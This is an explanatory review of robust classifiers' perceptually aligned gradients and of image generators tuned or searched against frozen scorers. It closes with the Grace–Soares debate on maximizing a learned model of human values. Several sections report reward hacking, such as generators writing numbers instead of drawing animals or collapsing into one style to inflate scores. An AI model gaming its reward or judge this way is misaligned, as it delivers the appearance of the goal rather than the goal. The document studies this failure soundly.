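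Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier f with its average over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], with n drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, then optimized images using the logit gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images again took on recognizable features of the target class. With noise of σ = 1, the images tended to show one object, while with σ = 0.25, parts of the object were scattered across the picture.

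This result supports the idea that robust classifiers in general have aligned gradients. It also makes repairing the scorer harder to distinguish from constraining the search, because the smoothed score is an average over augmented copies of the image, with noise as the only augmentation. The practical difference from constraining the search with augmentations is that this network had also trained on such noise, so it could handle the noisy copies.

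### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel arrangements. A small change to a photograph can move it along the surface to another natural image, or off the surface. They propose that robust classifiers become especially insensitive to changes that move an image off the surface.

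For small changes, this is the same as saying that the gradient lies along the surface. Let u be random noise with a small standard deviation σ in every direction. The output changes by about ∇f · u, and the average square of this is σ²‖∇f‖². If we allow only the part of the noise that leaves the surface, the average square is σ²‖∇_off f‖², where ∇_off f is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Dividing the two gives

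‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is the share of the squared gradient that points away from natural images. If the output barely responds to off-surface noise, this share is small, and following the gradient changes a photograph into something close to another natural image.

Why training would favour this is harder to explain, because common robustness methods penalize sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the training images all lie on the surface. The classifier must respond to changes along it to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy. Sensitivity to off-surface changes doesn't help reduce the training loss, so training can remove it without making the loss worse.

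They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several ways of making a classifier robust, and used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the surface. As they strengthened the robustness term, sensitivity to changes off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. The gradients also became more similar to those of a diffusion model, which stood in for an ideal classifier's gradients. When they strengthened the term further, the networks also stopped responding to meaningful changes. Accuracy then fell steeply, and the gradients became less similar to the diffusion model's.

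This is the most convincing explanation so far, partly because it predicts that too much robustness will hurt. But the surface and the similarity measure both came from other neural networks, and the team has no rigorous proof that robust training makes a classifier insensitive to changes that move an image off the surface. The theorem also applies only to very small changes around a natural image, so it can't be used to predict where 60 large steps from a blurry starting image will end.

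The theory also suggests that following good gradients won't necessarily produce a complete scene. Srinivas and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier responds only to the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. If the background is unrelated to the label, changing it doesn't affect the classifier's output, so maximizing that output won't produce a background.

### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

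Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried the reverse. They trained classifiers on unaltered images and added a term to the loss that pulled each input gradient towards a target direction g:

L = L_CE + λ Σ_y (1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g(x, y)))

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, f_y is the output for class y, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The best targets came from a diffusion model. Each was the difference between the model's gradients with and without the label y, which classifier-free guidance also uses.

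The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attacks with L2 limits of 0.5 and 1. The team trained the adversarial classifier at 0.5.

| ResNet-18 | No attack (%) | Limit 0.5 (%) | Limit 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients matched to a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 30.43 |
| Adversarial training | 86.79 | 60.82 | 18.81 |

Training a network to have better gradients made it fairly robust, even though the training included no attacked images. Increasing λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the network more robust.

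In one of the simpler variants, Ganz and colleagues picked one arbitrary training image per class and trained every gradient for that class to point towards it. Accuracy at a limit of 0.5 was still 46.63%. One picture of a frog is a crude description of what makes an image more frog-like, so much of the robustness may come from having consistent, smoothly varying gradients, whether or not they closely match human perception.

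### How much does it improve diffusion guidance?

Kawar and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to guide a diffusion model. Because guidance applies the classifier to noisy images, they added diffusion noise to each training image first, then attacked the noisy image with an L2 limit of 0.5 and at most seven steps. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, because full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the network early in training.

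They generated 50,000 ImageNet images at 128 × 128 pixels with a diffusion model that already received the class label:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Adding guidance from the ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and switching to the adversarially trained one lowered it by another 0.12. Almost all of the improvement in FID therefore came from adding guidance, not from adversarial training.

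The adversarially trained classifier's higher precision and lower recall are also hard to attribute to better gradients, because stronger guidance usually has the same effect. Its guidance scale was 1, while the ordinary classifier's was 0.5. Each scale was the best in its own search, so the choice was fair, but the ordinary classifier might also have reached a precision of 0.82 at a higher scale. Plotting precision against recall over many scales would settle this.

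The survey of human raters is better evidence. Kawar and colleagues made 200 pairs of images, using the same class and random seed for both images in a pair but a different classifier for each. About 25 people per pair chose the more realistic and better-matching image or said the two were the same. More raters preferred the adversarially trained version in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary version in 31.5%. If the pairs are independent, chance is very unlikely to explain this split of 123 pairs to 63.

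But a win by 13 votes to 12 counts as much as one by 25 to 0. Of all 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest indicated no difference. Excluding those, the split was about 55% to 45%. When the team required 80% agreement among people who chose a side, the adversarially trained classifier won 21.5% of pairs, the ordinary one won 8.5%, and 70% had no winner. Where the ordinary classifier won, its images mostly had better lighting, colour or focus.

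The gain is real but small. It may be small partly because the ordinary classifier had also been trained on noise, which already improves gradients, and because the diffusion model was given the class and could correct many errors. An unconditional diffusion model would be a harder test, because the classifier would have to supply all the class information. Kawar and colleagues write that the adversarially trained classifier's gradients can't count as adversarial to the evaluation metrics, since they show recognizable features. Santurkar and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about their own images, so it would help to score the guided images with held-out classifiers, as Dinh and colleagues did for ordinary guidance.

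### Adversarially trained CLIP

The difference is much larger when there is no diffusion model to clean up the image. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image network on attacked images. The attack moves an image's vector away from its caption's vector, and the network is trained to bring the two closer again. They kept the text network frozen and used an L2 limit of 1.5, about one brightness level per pixel value, because they wanted better gradients rather than maximum robustness.

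They tested the result in CLIPDraw, a program that draws pictures by adjusting a set of curves to raise the CLIP score. Two CLIP models that had not guided the drawings each matched every one of 100 drawings to one of the 100 prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Scorer | Augmentations | ConvNeXt judge | ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | No | 19 | 32 |
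| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31 | 70 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | Yes | 52 | 72 |

Without augmentations, drawings made with ordinary CLIP did no better than chance, even though curves can't produce pixel-level static. Adversarial training helped a lot, but augmentations alone helped more. When augmentations were already in use, adversarial training added 21 points according to one judge and 2 according to the other. Both judges are ordinary CLIP models and may share weaknesses with the ordinary scorer, so these figures could underestimate the benefit of adversarial training.

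Ganz and Elad also generated pictures by optimizing pixels directly. They kept the augmentations and chose a promising starting image from a simple statistical model of small photographs. On COCO captions, their pictures had a CLIPScore of 34.7, the highest in their comparison, but an FID of 42.3. GLIDE, a diffusion model with 40 times as many parameters, had an FID of 12.2. Ganz and Elad suggest that their pictures are too colourful and artistic to resemble COCO photographs. This is plausible, but we would also expect a very high CLIPScore and a poor FID if the search were still exploiting CLIP to some extent.

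In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a noisy grey image and maximized its score for a text by gradient steps, with no augmentations, image prior or selected starting point. Ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise. The adversarially trained versions produced pictures with much less high-frequency noise and clearly recognizable features described in the text, including famous paintings and people. With augmentations, ordinary CLIP produced meaningful pictures too, but those from the adversarially trained models were still clearly better.

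They also used adversarially trained CLIP to recover photographs from their vectors, which contain only 640 numbers. The search reproduced the subjects, colours and structure of the originals, and sometimes small details such as lettering. Fort and Whitaker had recovered the main content of a photograph from ordinary CLIP, but they needed augmentations and a sum of resolutions. Different random starts mostly produced shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene, which suggests that the vector determines the content but constrains its position only loosely.

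One of their training methods shows how to add robustness without losing the connection to text. It trains a new image network φ by minimizing

max over δ of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

so the vector of an attacked photograph stays close to the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one. The text network still works with the new vectors and needs no retraining.

Croce and colleagues also have quantitative evidence that adversarial training moved CLIP's representation closer to human perception. In one test, a model has to pick which of two images people consider more similar to a third. A ConvNeXt CLIP model got 87.2% right before adversarial training and 90.6% or 92.3% after, depending on the training method. When they attacked the third image with changes of up to 4/255, the original model got 0.0% right, and the two adversarially trained ones got 74.3% and 81.9%.

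### Lower accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training usually makes models less accurate, but judging similarity is an exception. Croce and colleagues found that the same models became less accurate at classifying ordinary images, and the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers described above also lost accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss can be unavoidable. In their model, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other. Their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right more than 99.99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.08 can move that mean to the other class's average, which makes the classifier almost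 always wrong. An adversarially trained classifier relies on the strong feature instead and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. No classifier for this data can have both 99% ordinary accuracy and more than 19% accuracy under attack.

Photographs may or may not resemble this model, but it fits the accuracy losses that researchers see. Training with a smaller attack radius reduces these losses. *MAGIC* (2022), for example, generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained against small attacks and keeps a high accuracy. A classifier apparently needs less robustness to have aligned gradients than to be secure against attacks.

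### Outside the training radius

Adversarial training gives no formal guarantee, only resistance to the attacks that people have tried. In the CIFAR-10 table, doubling the attack limit cut the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 60.82% to 18.81%. Randomized smoothing does come with a proof. If the smoothed classifier gives its top class a probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change with an L2 norm below

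R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter its decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 1.16. Kaur and colleagues used changes of up to 40 for their large adversarial examples, about 34 times as far.

Croce and colleagues confirmed that large enough changes to an image reduce their models' accuracy to zero, and they treated this as a check that the attack worked. Changes that large can alter what the image shows, so a person has to look at the result.

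Images optimized beyond the training limit often look surprisingly good. Santurkar and colleagues ran 500 steps against a classifier trained on changes of up to 3.5, but allowed changes of up to 300. A black image is only about 388 away from a white one, so the limit of 300 hardly constrained the search. The photographs still turned into recognizable members of the target classes. Optimizing against an ordinary classifier would have produced noise long before that.

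Kaur and colleagues report that their synthesized images often lack global coherence. Their "solar dish", for example, consists of several overlapping dishes, similar to the scattered pieces of bell pepper in feature visualization. Making a classifier insensitive to small changes doesn't prevent this.

Adversarial training also doesn't stop a classifier from relying on visible but irrelevant clues. Santurkar and colleagues trained one classifier to tell horses from zebras, using attacks that could change each pixel value only slightly. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the attempt failed, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. An attacker limited to small changes can't add a blue sky, so training against such attacks doesn't penalize the classifier for relying on one.

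## What happens when a generator is trained or searched against a frozen scorer?

The score rises quickly, and for a while the pictures usually get better too. If the optimization continues, they tend to become alike, oversaturated or deformed while the score keeps rising. They seldom turn into static, probably because the generator still builds them from what it learned about real images.

To improve text-to-image models, developers train or search them against frozen scorers, most of which are built on CLIP. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear model that uses CLIP's image vector, but not the prompt, to predict how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10. HPSv2 and PickScore are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. ImageReward predicts similar preferences using BLIP, another image-text model.

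Tuning changes the generator's weights, so it affects every later picture. Searching keeps the weights fixed and looks for starting noise that the generator turns into a high-scoring picture. Classifier guidance also keeps the weights fixed, but it steers the denoising steps instead of choosing the starting noise.

### A penalty for leaving the original model

Tuning with a penalty maximizes

E[s(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

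Here p is the tuned generator's distribution of pictures for a prompt, p_ref is the original generator's, and E is the average over pictures from p. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the same pictures. It is zero if the generator hasn't changed, and large if the generator often makes pictures that the original would almost never make. The factor β sets how much extra score is needed to offset a given divergence. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) adds up the penalty over the denoising steps, and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the penalty as an anchor that preserves the model's general capabilities.

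We can work out the ideal result. Define

p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(s(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*), which is highest when p = p*. Zhou and colleagues sampled from a distribution of the same form for feature visualization, except that their β multiplied the score instead of dividing it.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to make two pictures whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the ideal tuned model makes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other, and with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as often. With β = 0, the ideal model makes only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. The objective itself therefore causes some loss of variety, even with a perfect scorer.

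### Reinforcement learning on samples

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a decision. Their method, DDPO, generates a batch of pictures, scores the finished ones, and makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. Each step draws the next image from a normal distribution, so the program can calculate its probability exactly. The gradient for the weights θ is

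E[ s(x₀) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

where c is the prompt and x₀ the finished picture. The scorer's own gradient doesn't appear, so the score can be any number that a program can calculate, including the size of the image file.

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion to raise ImageReward on four prompts and used the aesthetic predictor as a held-out measure. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures. The pictures still looked good at 20,000, so the overoptimization was not severe.

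Many newer generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards an image. After the random start, sampling is normally deterministic, but reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add noise at every step and correct the direction so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. They make 24 pictures for each prompt and rate each one relative to its group:

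A_i = (s_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes pictures with a positive A_i more likely. The tuned and original models draw each step from normal distributions with the same variance, so the KL penalty is simply the squared distance between their means, divided by twice that variance.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tuned for three targets: GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects; a text task, which checks whether a sign has the right words; and PickScore. The table gives the target score on test prompts and three other scores on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. One of these, DeQA, comes from a multimodal language model that rates distortion and damaged texture.

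| Target | KL penalty | Target score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval (originally 0.63) | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text (originally 0.59) | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (originally 21.72) | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
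| | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The model reached 0.95 on GenEval whether or not it was trained with the penalty, but without the penalty its pictures got much worse according to all three judges. Much of the gain in following prompts seems real, because after training on prompts with two to four objects, the model drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

Without the penalty, the pictures in the PickScore runs converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. This failure doesn't show in the table's PickScore rows, which look fine with or without the penalty, because the judges rate one picture at a time.

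These scorers may also miss deformed objects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of generated pictures, each with one structurally intact picture and one with visible structural errors. DeQA scored the intact picture higher in 51% of pairs, HPSv2 in 53% and the aesthetic predictor in 42%, where guessing would give 50%. ImageReward did better, at 68% with ties counted as half. The steady DeQA and aesthetic scores in the Flow-GRPO experiment are therefore weak evidence that the tuned model draws hands and limbs correctly.

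Hong and colleagues also tuned Janus-Pro, another image generator, for about 3,000 steps against several scorers. With HPSv2 as the target, the colours became too vivid, the images matched the prompt less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training against an object detector gave simpler, less varied scenes. Every scorer they tried led to structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

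Tuning still helped overall on WISE, a separate benchmark, where the realism score rose from 0.355 for the original model to 0.452 for the one tuned on HPSv2. So a tuned model can exploit its scorer and still be better than the original.

### Backpropagating through the sampler

If the scorer is a neural network, the program can backpropagate the score through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues call this DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). They keep the original weights W₀ fixed and use LoRA, which trains only a small addition, BA, the product of two thin matrices.

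Backpropagating through only the last denoising step worked better than backpropagating through all 50, apparently because gradients explode over a long chain. The best version also adds fresh noise to the finished image and denoises it again a few times, which makes the gradient less erratic. This version raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

The main experiment ran for 10,000 steps with 16 images per step. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 raised its HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.3536, while the best untuned generator in the comparison scored 0.2786. Tuning on PickScore instead, with HPSv2 held out for evaluation, raised the HPSv2 score only to 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain from tuning on HPSv2 directly. That is less agreement than we might expect from two CLIP models trained to predict people's choices. The rest of the gain from tuning on HPSv2 isn't necessarily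 spurious, because HPSv2 may reward real qualities that PickScore weights less.

Some of the improvement is visible. The model tuned on several scores together drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, while the original did so less than half the time. But the tuned model also added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Tuning on the aesthetic score alone improved the pictures at first, but then they became nearly identical. Switching off a random 95% of the scorer's units during training didn't prevent this. Clark and colleagues also briefly tried tuning on the plain CLIP score, which kept rising while the pictures got worse.

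### Searching over the starting noise

*ReNO*, by Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), follows the gradient to better starting noise. It uses generators that turn noise into a picture in one step, which avoids the long chain of gradients. The update is

ε ← ε + η∇[ λK(ε) + Σᵢ λᵢsᵢ(G(ε, c), c) ]

where ε is the noise, G the frozen generator, the sᵢ are scorers and the λ's are weights. The term K keeps the noise at a typical length:

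K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

The regularization term is highest when the noise's length, ‖ε‖, is √(d − 1), or about 128 for noise with d = 16,384 numbers. It constrains only the length, so noise with an unusual pattern gets the same value as random noise of that length. A limit of 50 steps and a cap on the gradient also help keep the search near its start.

On a small set of prompts, a search that optimized only the CLIP score raised it from 0.362 to 0.483 and raised colour accuracy from 60.4% to 70.1%. A search that optimized CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward together raised the CLIP score only to 0.437, but its images followed the prompts better, with a colour accuracy of 82.1%.

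That colour score isn't fully independent, because it comes from a question-answering version of BLIP, the model ImageReward is built on. But the score on GenEval, which uses an object detector, also rose, from 0.49 to 0.62. People preferred the optimized pictures to the same generator's ordinary ones in up to 77% of comparisons, on about 1,000 prompts.

Eyring and colleagues also left each scorer out of the search in turn and used it to evaluate the results, much like the second model in FuseDream's comparison. The left-out score improved for 80% to 95% of the pictures. Variety also increased slightly. Each search starts from its own random noise and stays fairly close to it, so the searches don't all end at the same picture.

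Another option is to generate many pictures and keep the one that scores best. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) test this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, where they call the scorer a verifier. They ran FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, on the DrawBench prompts with a search budget of 96 pictures per prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the held-out judge, rated the chosen pictures from 0 to 100. The combined method picks the picture with the best average rank on the other three scores.

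| Score used to choose | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing by the aesthetic score slightly lowered CLIPScore, and choosing by CLIPScore slightly lowered the aesthetic score, but Gemini's rating rose in every case. The gains were two to four points out of 100, and it is hard to tell how much of that people would notice. On ImageNet classes, choosing by a classifier's logit greatly reduced variety, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking.

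### Gradients or the best of n

Picking the best of n candidates can make a picture at most n times as likely as before, because a picture can be selected only if it is among the candidates. With 96 candidates, a picture that the generator makes once in a billion attempts is selected at most about once in ten million searches. The KL divergence from the original model can't exceed log 96, or about 4.6. Gradient methods have no such limit, which makes them more powerful and better able to find rare pictures that exploit the scorer.

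In noise search, the measured differences between following the scorer's gradient and using simpler methods are modest. Eyring and colleagues compared *ReNO*, which follows the gradient, with ImageSelect, which picks among finished pictures from the same generator. Colour accuracy was 55% for the plain generator, 72% with ImageSelect and 78% with *ReNO*, so selection achieved about three-quarters of the gain. On prompts about spatial relations, the two methods were practically equal. Ma and colleagues report that on ImageNet, following the true gradient had no significant advantage over trying small random changes to the noise, and it took more compute.

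Independent random candidates reached higher target scores and slightly higher Gemini ratings on DrawBench than a local search, which makes small changes to one starting point. On ImageNet, the local search preserved more variety. The results therefore depend on how widely a search ranges as well as whether it uses gradients.

The gap in power is clearer for tuning, where DRaFT reached a higher HPSv2 score than picking the best of 16 images. But none of these results compares images at the same target score, so they don't show whether gradients do more damage per unit of score gained. Reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the scorer's gradient either, still produced most of the failures that researchers found with DRaFT.

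### Static, style and spelling

The clearest case of noise came from a scorer that isn't a neural network. Black and colleagues rewarded images whose files were large after JPEG compression, and the images eventually became high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. Clark and colleagues used a similar objective and saw strong fine texture, as well as an octopus with more than eight arms. Noise is hard to compress, so the score measured file size correctly, but the objective didn't require the picture to still show an animal.

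Among the learned scorers, the damage closest to noise came from tuning on GenEval without a penalty, where DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77. Most other failures look natural but wrong. Pictures that repeat one style can each be attractive, and someone who sees only one can't notice the problem. Oversaturated colours exaggerate something people often like. Deformed limbs have convincing skin and fur, but the parts fit together wrongly.

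Black and colleagues tuned a model to draw a given number of animals, scoring each picture by how well a description from LLaVA, a vision-language model, matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This writing resembles the words in CLIP-optimized pictures, but it arose without any gradient from the scorer.

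Clark and colleagues also tuned a generator so that a ResNet-50 classifier would label its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals kept their shapes but took on visibly cat-like textures. Unlike a pixel search, tuning has to find one change to the generator's weights that works for many pictures, and this requirement may favour features people can see.

### What each remedy gives up

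Liu and colleagues reached almost the same target scores with the KL penalty as without it, but training took longer, and some prompts still produced pictures that exploited the scorer. A very large β would also prevent useful changes. And since the penalty only compares the model with its original version, it can't correct errors that the original already made often.

Early stopping gives up some of the score, and someone has to decide when to stop. Black and colleagues did this by looking at the pictures and choosing the last version of the model before they deteriorated. They cite language-model research suggesting that a KL penalty may be equivalent to early stopping. The Flow-GRPO results contradict this for images, because the penalized model reached the same high score without the damage.

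Clark and colleagues found that a third method worked better than either of the other two: multiplying the LoRA addition by a factor α below 1 after training, so the weights become W₀ + αBA. This weakens the effect of tuning, but users can adjust α without retraining. When they tuned on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, this method gave the best balance between the two scores. Their KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, whereas Liu and colleagues applied it at every step, which may explain why the two groups disagree about how well the penalty works.

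Combining scorers helps when they have different weaknesses, but it lowers the highest score reached on each one and requires choosing weights. A poorly chosen scorer can also make the combination worse. On a benchmark of complex prompts, Ma and colleagues got better results from ImageReward alone than from their combination, which included the aesthetic score. Hong and colleagues found that adding an object detector to HPSv2 made training more stable but didn't remove deformed objects, because neither scorer reliably penalizes them.

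They then added a scorer for that problem. A program used about 200 example pictures to refine the wording of a question that asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic errors. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The picture without such errors scored higher in 80% of the test pairs. Adding this scorer to HPSv2 raised realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547.

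This new scorer is also frozen, so training the generator further may expose its weaknesses. *HPSv3++* (2026) argues that scorers should adapt, because frozen ones become miscalibrated as tuning moves the generator's output away from the pictures the scorers were trained on. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests searching for images that expose a verifier's weaknesses, then training a more robust verifier on them. A GAN's discriminator already learns this way, but it has real photographs for comparison. A preference scorer needs new human judgements of the new pictures, and its scores before and after an update are not directly comparable. Retraining can also fail to remove the weaknesses, as it partly did with the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues.

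## What do these images show about relying on a learned judge of what people value?

These images show that a learned judge can be accurate on ordinary cases and still give its highest scores to things nobody wants. That is a problem for anyone who plans to search for whatever the judge rates highest, but it is less clear that AI systems have to use a judge this way. In 2022 this question became part of a long argument about AI risk, with a picture of a face as the main example.

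### The maximally face-like image

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists what she sees as gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. One step is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2009 that an AI whose goals lacked just one component of human values could create a future that people would find worthless. Without boredom, for example, it might repeat a single perfect moment again and again.

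Grace thinks this shows only that value doesn't survive the complete removal of a component. She argues that a system trained on many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to leave a component out. Human faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but networks trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. As evidence, Grace included eight GAN-generated faces from a website, without specially selecting them. She had once come across a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

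Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that an AI may well learn what a face is, but the most face-like thing it can find won't look much like a human face. His other objections included doubts about whether anyone could aim an AI at a human concept at all.

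The people who took Soares's side mostly predicted the result of this experiment without running it. Ege Erdil, who went through Grace's post in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, was fairly sure that the image a GAN's discriminator scores highest would not look like a face. Another commenter expected an image at least as strange as DeepDream's.

Experiments with other categories support Soares when the optimizer changes raw pixels and the scorer is an ordinary classifier or CLIP. They support him less when the classifier is adversarially trained, because the same search then often produces a recognizable, if incoherent, object. None of these experiments found the highest-scoring possible image. Gradient ascent stops at some high-scoring image, and a very different image may score higher.

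### Sampling and maximizing

Several critics objected that face generators don't look for the most face-like image. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among real photographs and s(x) is a judge's score, there are three different things a program might do:

- It can draw a sample from p(x). A face generator does this approximately, so its pictures look like typical faces.
- It can look for the maximum of s(x). Probability plays no part here, so an image that would never occur in a photograph can win.
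- It can draw a sample from a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)). This is a compromise, in which a larger β gives the score more influence over the result.

Grace and Soares can both be right, because Grace's faces are samples and Soares was talking about the image that scores highest. A network can model typical faces well while a related network gives its top score to something else.

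One commenter proposed that "most face-like" could instead mean the most probable point in a GAN's latent space. The latent code follows a normal distribution, so this point is the all-zeros code, which produces an ordinary face in the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA. But choosing this point maximizes the probability of the code, not a judge's score. A reply compared it to looking for the most probable essay, which would be a single word. Someone who wants a good essay wants one that scores highly for quality.

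A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a generator proposes candidates, one in a million is junk, and the judge scores junk above every good candidate. If the program picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, it picks junk whenever there is any junk among them, which has probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

Suppose also that the scores of the good candidates follow a normal distribution. The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations above their average the best one scores.

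| Candidates | Chance of picking junk | Average score of the best good candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 5.3 |

The generator and the judge are the same in every row. Going from a thousand candidates to ten million improves the best good candidate by only about two standard deviations, while junk goes from very unlikely to almost certain. Inspecting samples would give hardly any warning, because someone who looked at a thousand would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no junk. Looking at eight faces would reveal even less.

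Fernandez would have been fairly happy with an error rate of one in a million, but Erdil pointed out that people will run powerful systems many times on many problems, so something will eventually go wrong. The example suggests that whether this rate is reassuring depends on how many candidates the system chooses from for each decision. If it makes a million decisions with one draw each, we should expect about one junk decision, but if it picks the best of a million candidates for each decision, we should expect about 632,000.

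The compromise can be safe or unsafe, depending on β, the weight given to the judge's score. Suppose the odds of drawing junk are 10⁻⁶ to 1 before weighting, all the good candidates have the same score, and junk scores 10 points more. The odds of drawing junk are then 10⁻⁶·exp(10β) to 1, which gives a probability of about 2% at β = 1, about 50% at β = 1.38, and 99.8% at β = 2. The safe range depends on how badly the judge overrates junk, which developers usually don't know in advance. Classifier guidance and tuning with a KL penalty both make this kind of compromise, so they can work well at one setting and badly at another.

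All of this assumes that junk outscores every good candidate, which can happen with real scorers. CLIP ranked some of the nearly blank canvases made by Gupta and colleagues above every photograph. But a generator trained on photographs might produce such a canvas far less than once in a million attempts, and if it can't produce one at all, selecting among its outputs will never find one.

### Would anyone maximize a judge of values?

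Erdil and others replied to the critics that an AI would use a model of human values to choose between actions, and choosing the action with the highest score is maximization. A model that only produces typical examples doesn't have to withstand maximization. Erdil compared maximizing the score to designing proteins by training a classifier to predict some property, freezing it, and searching for the input it scores highest. He had seen a talk that said this method gives useless results.

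Another commenter made the comparison with actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. The critic learns from labels or rewards. If these stop but the actor keeps training, the critic becomes a frozen scorer whose mistakes the actor may learn to exploit. Tuning image generators against frozen preference scorers has produced this kind of failure.

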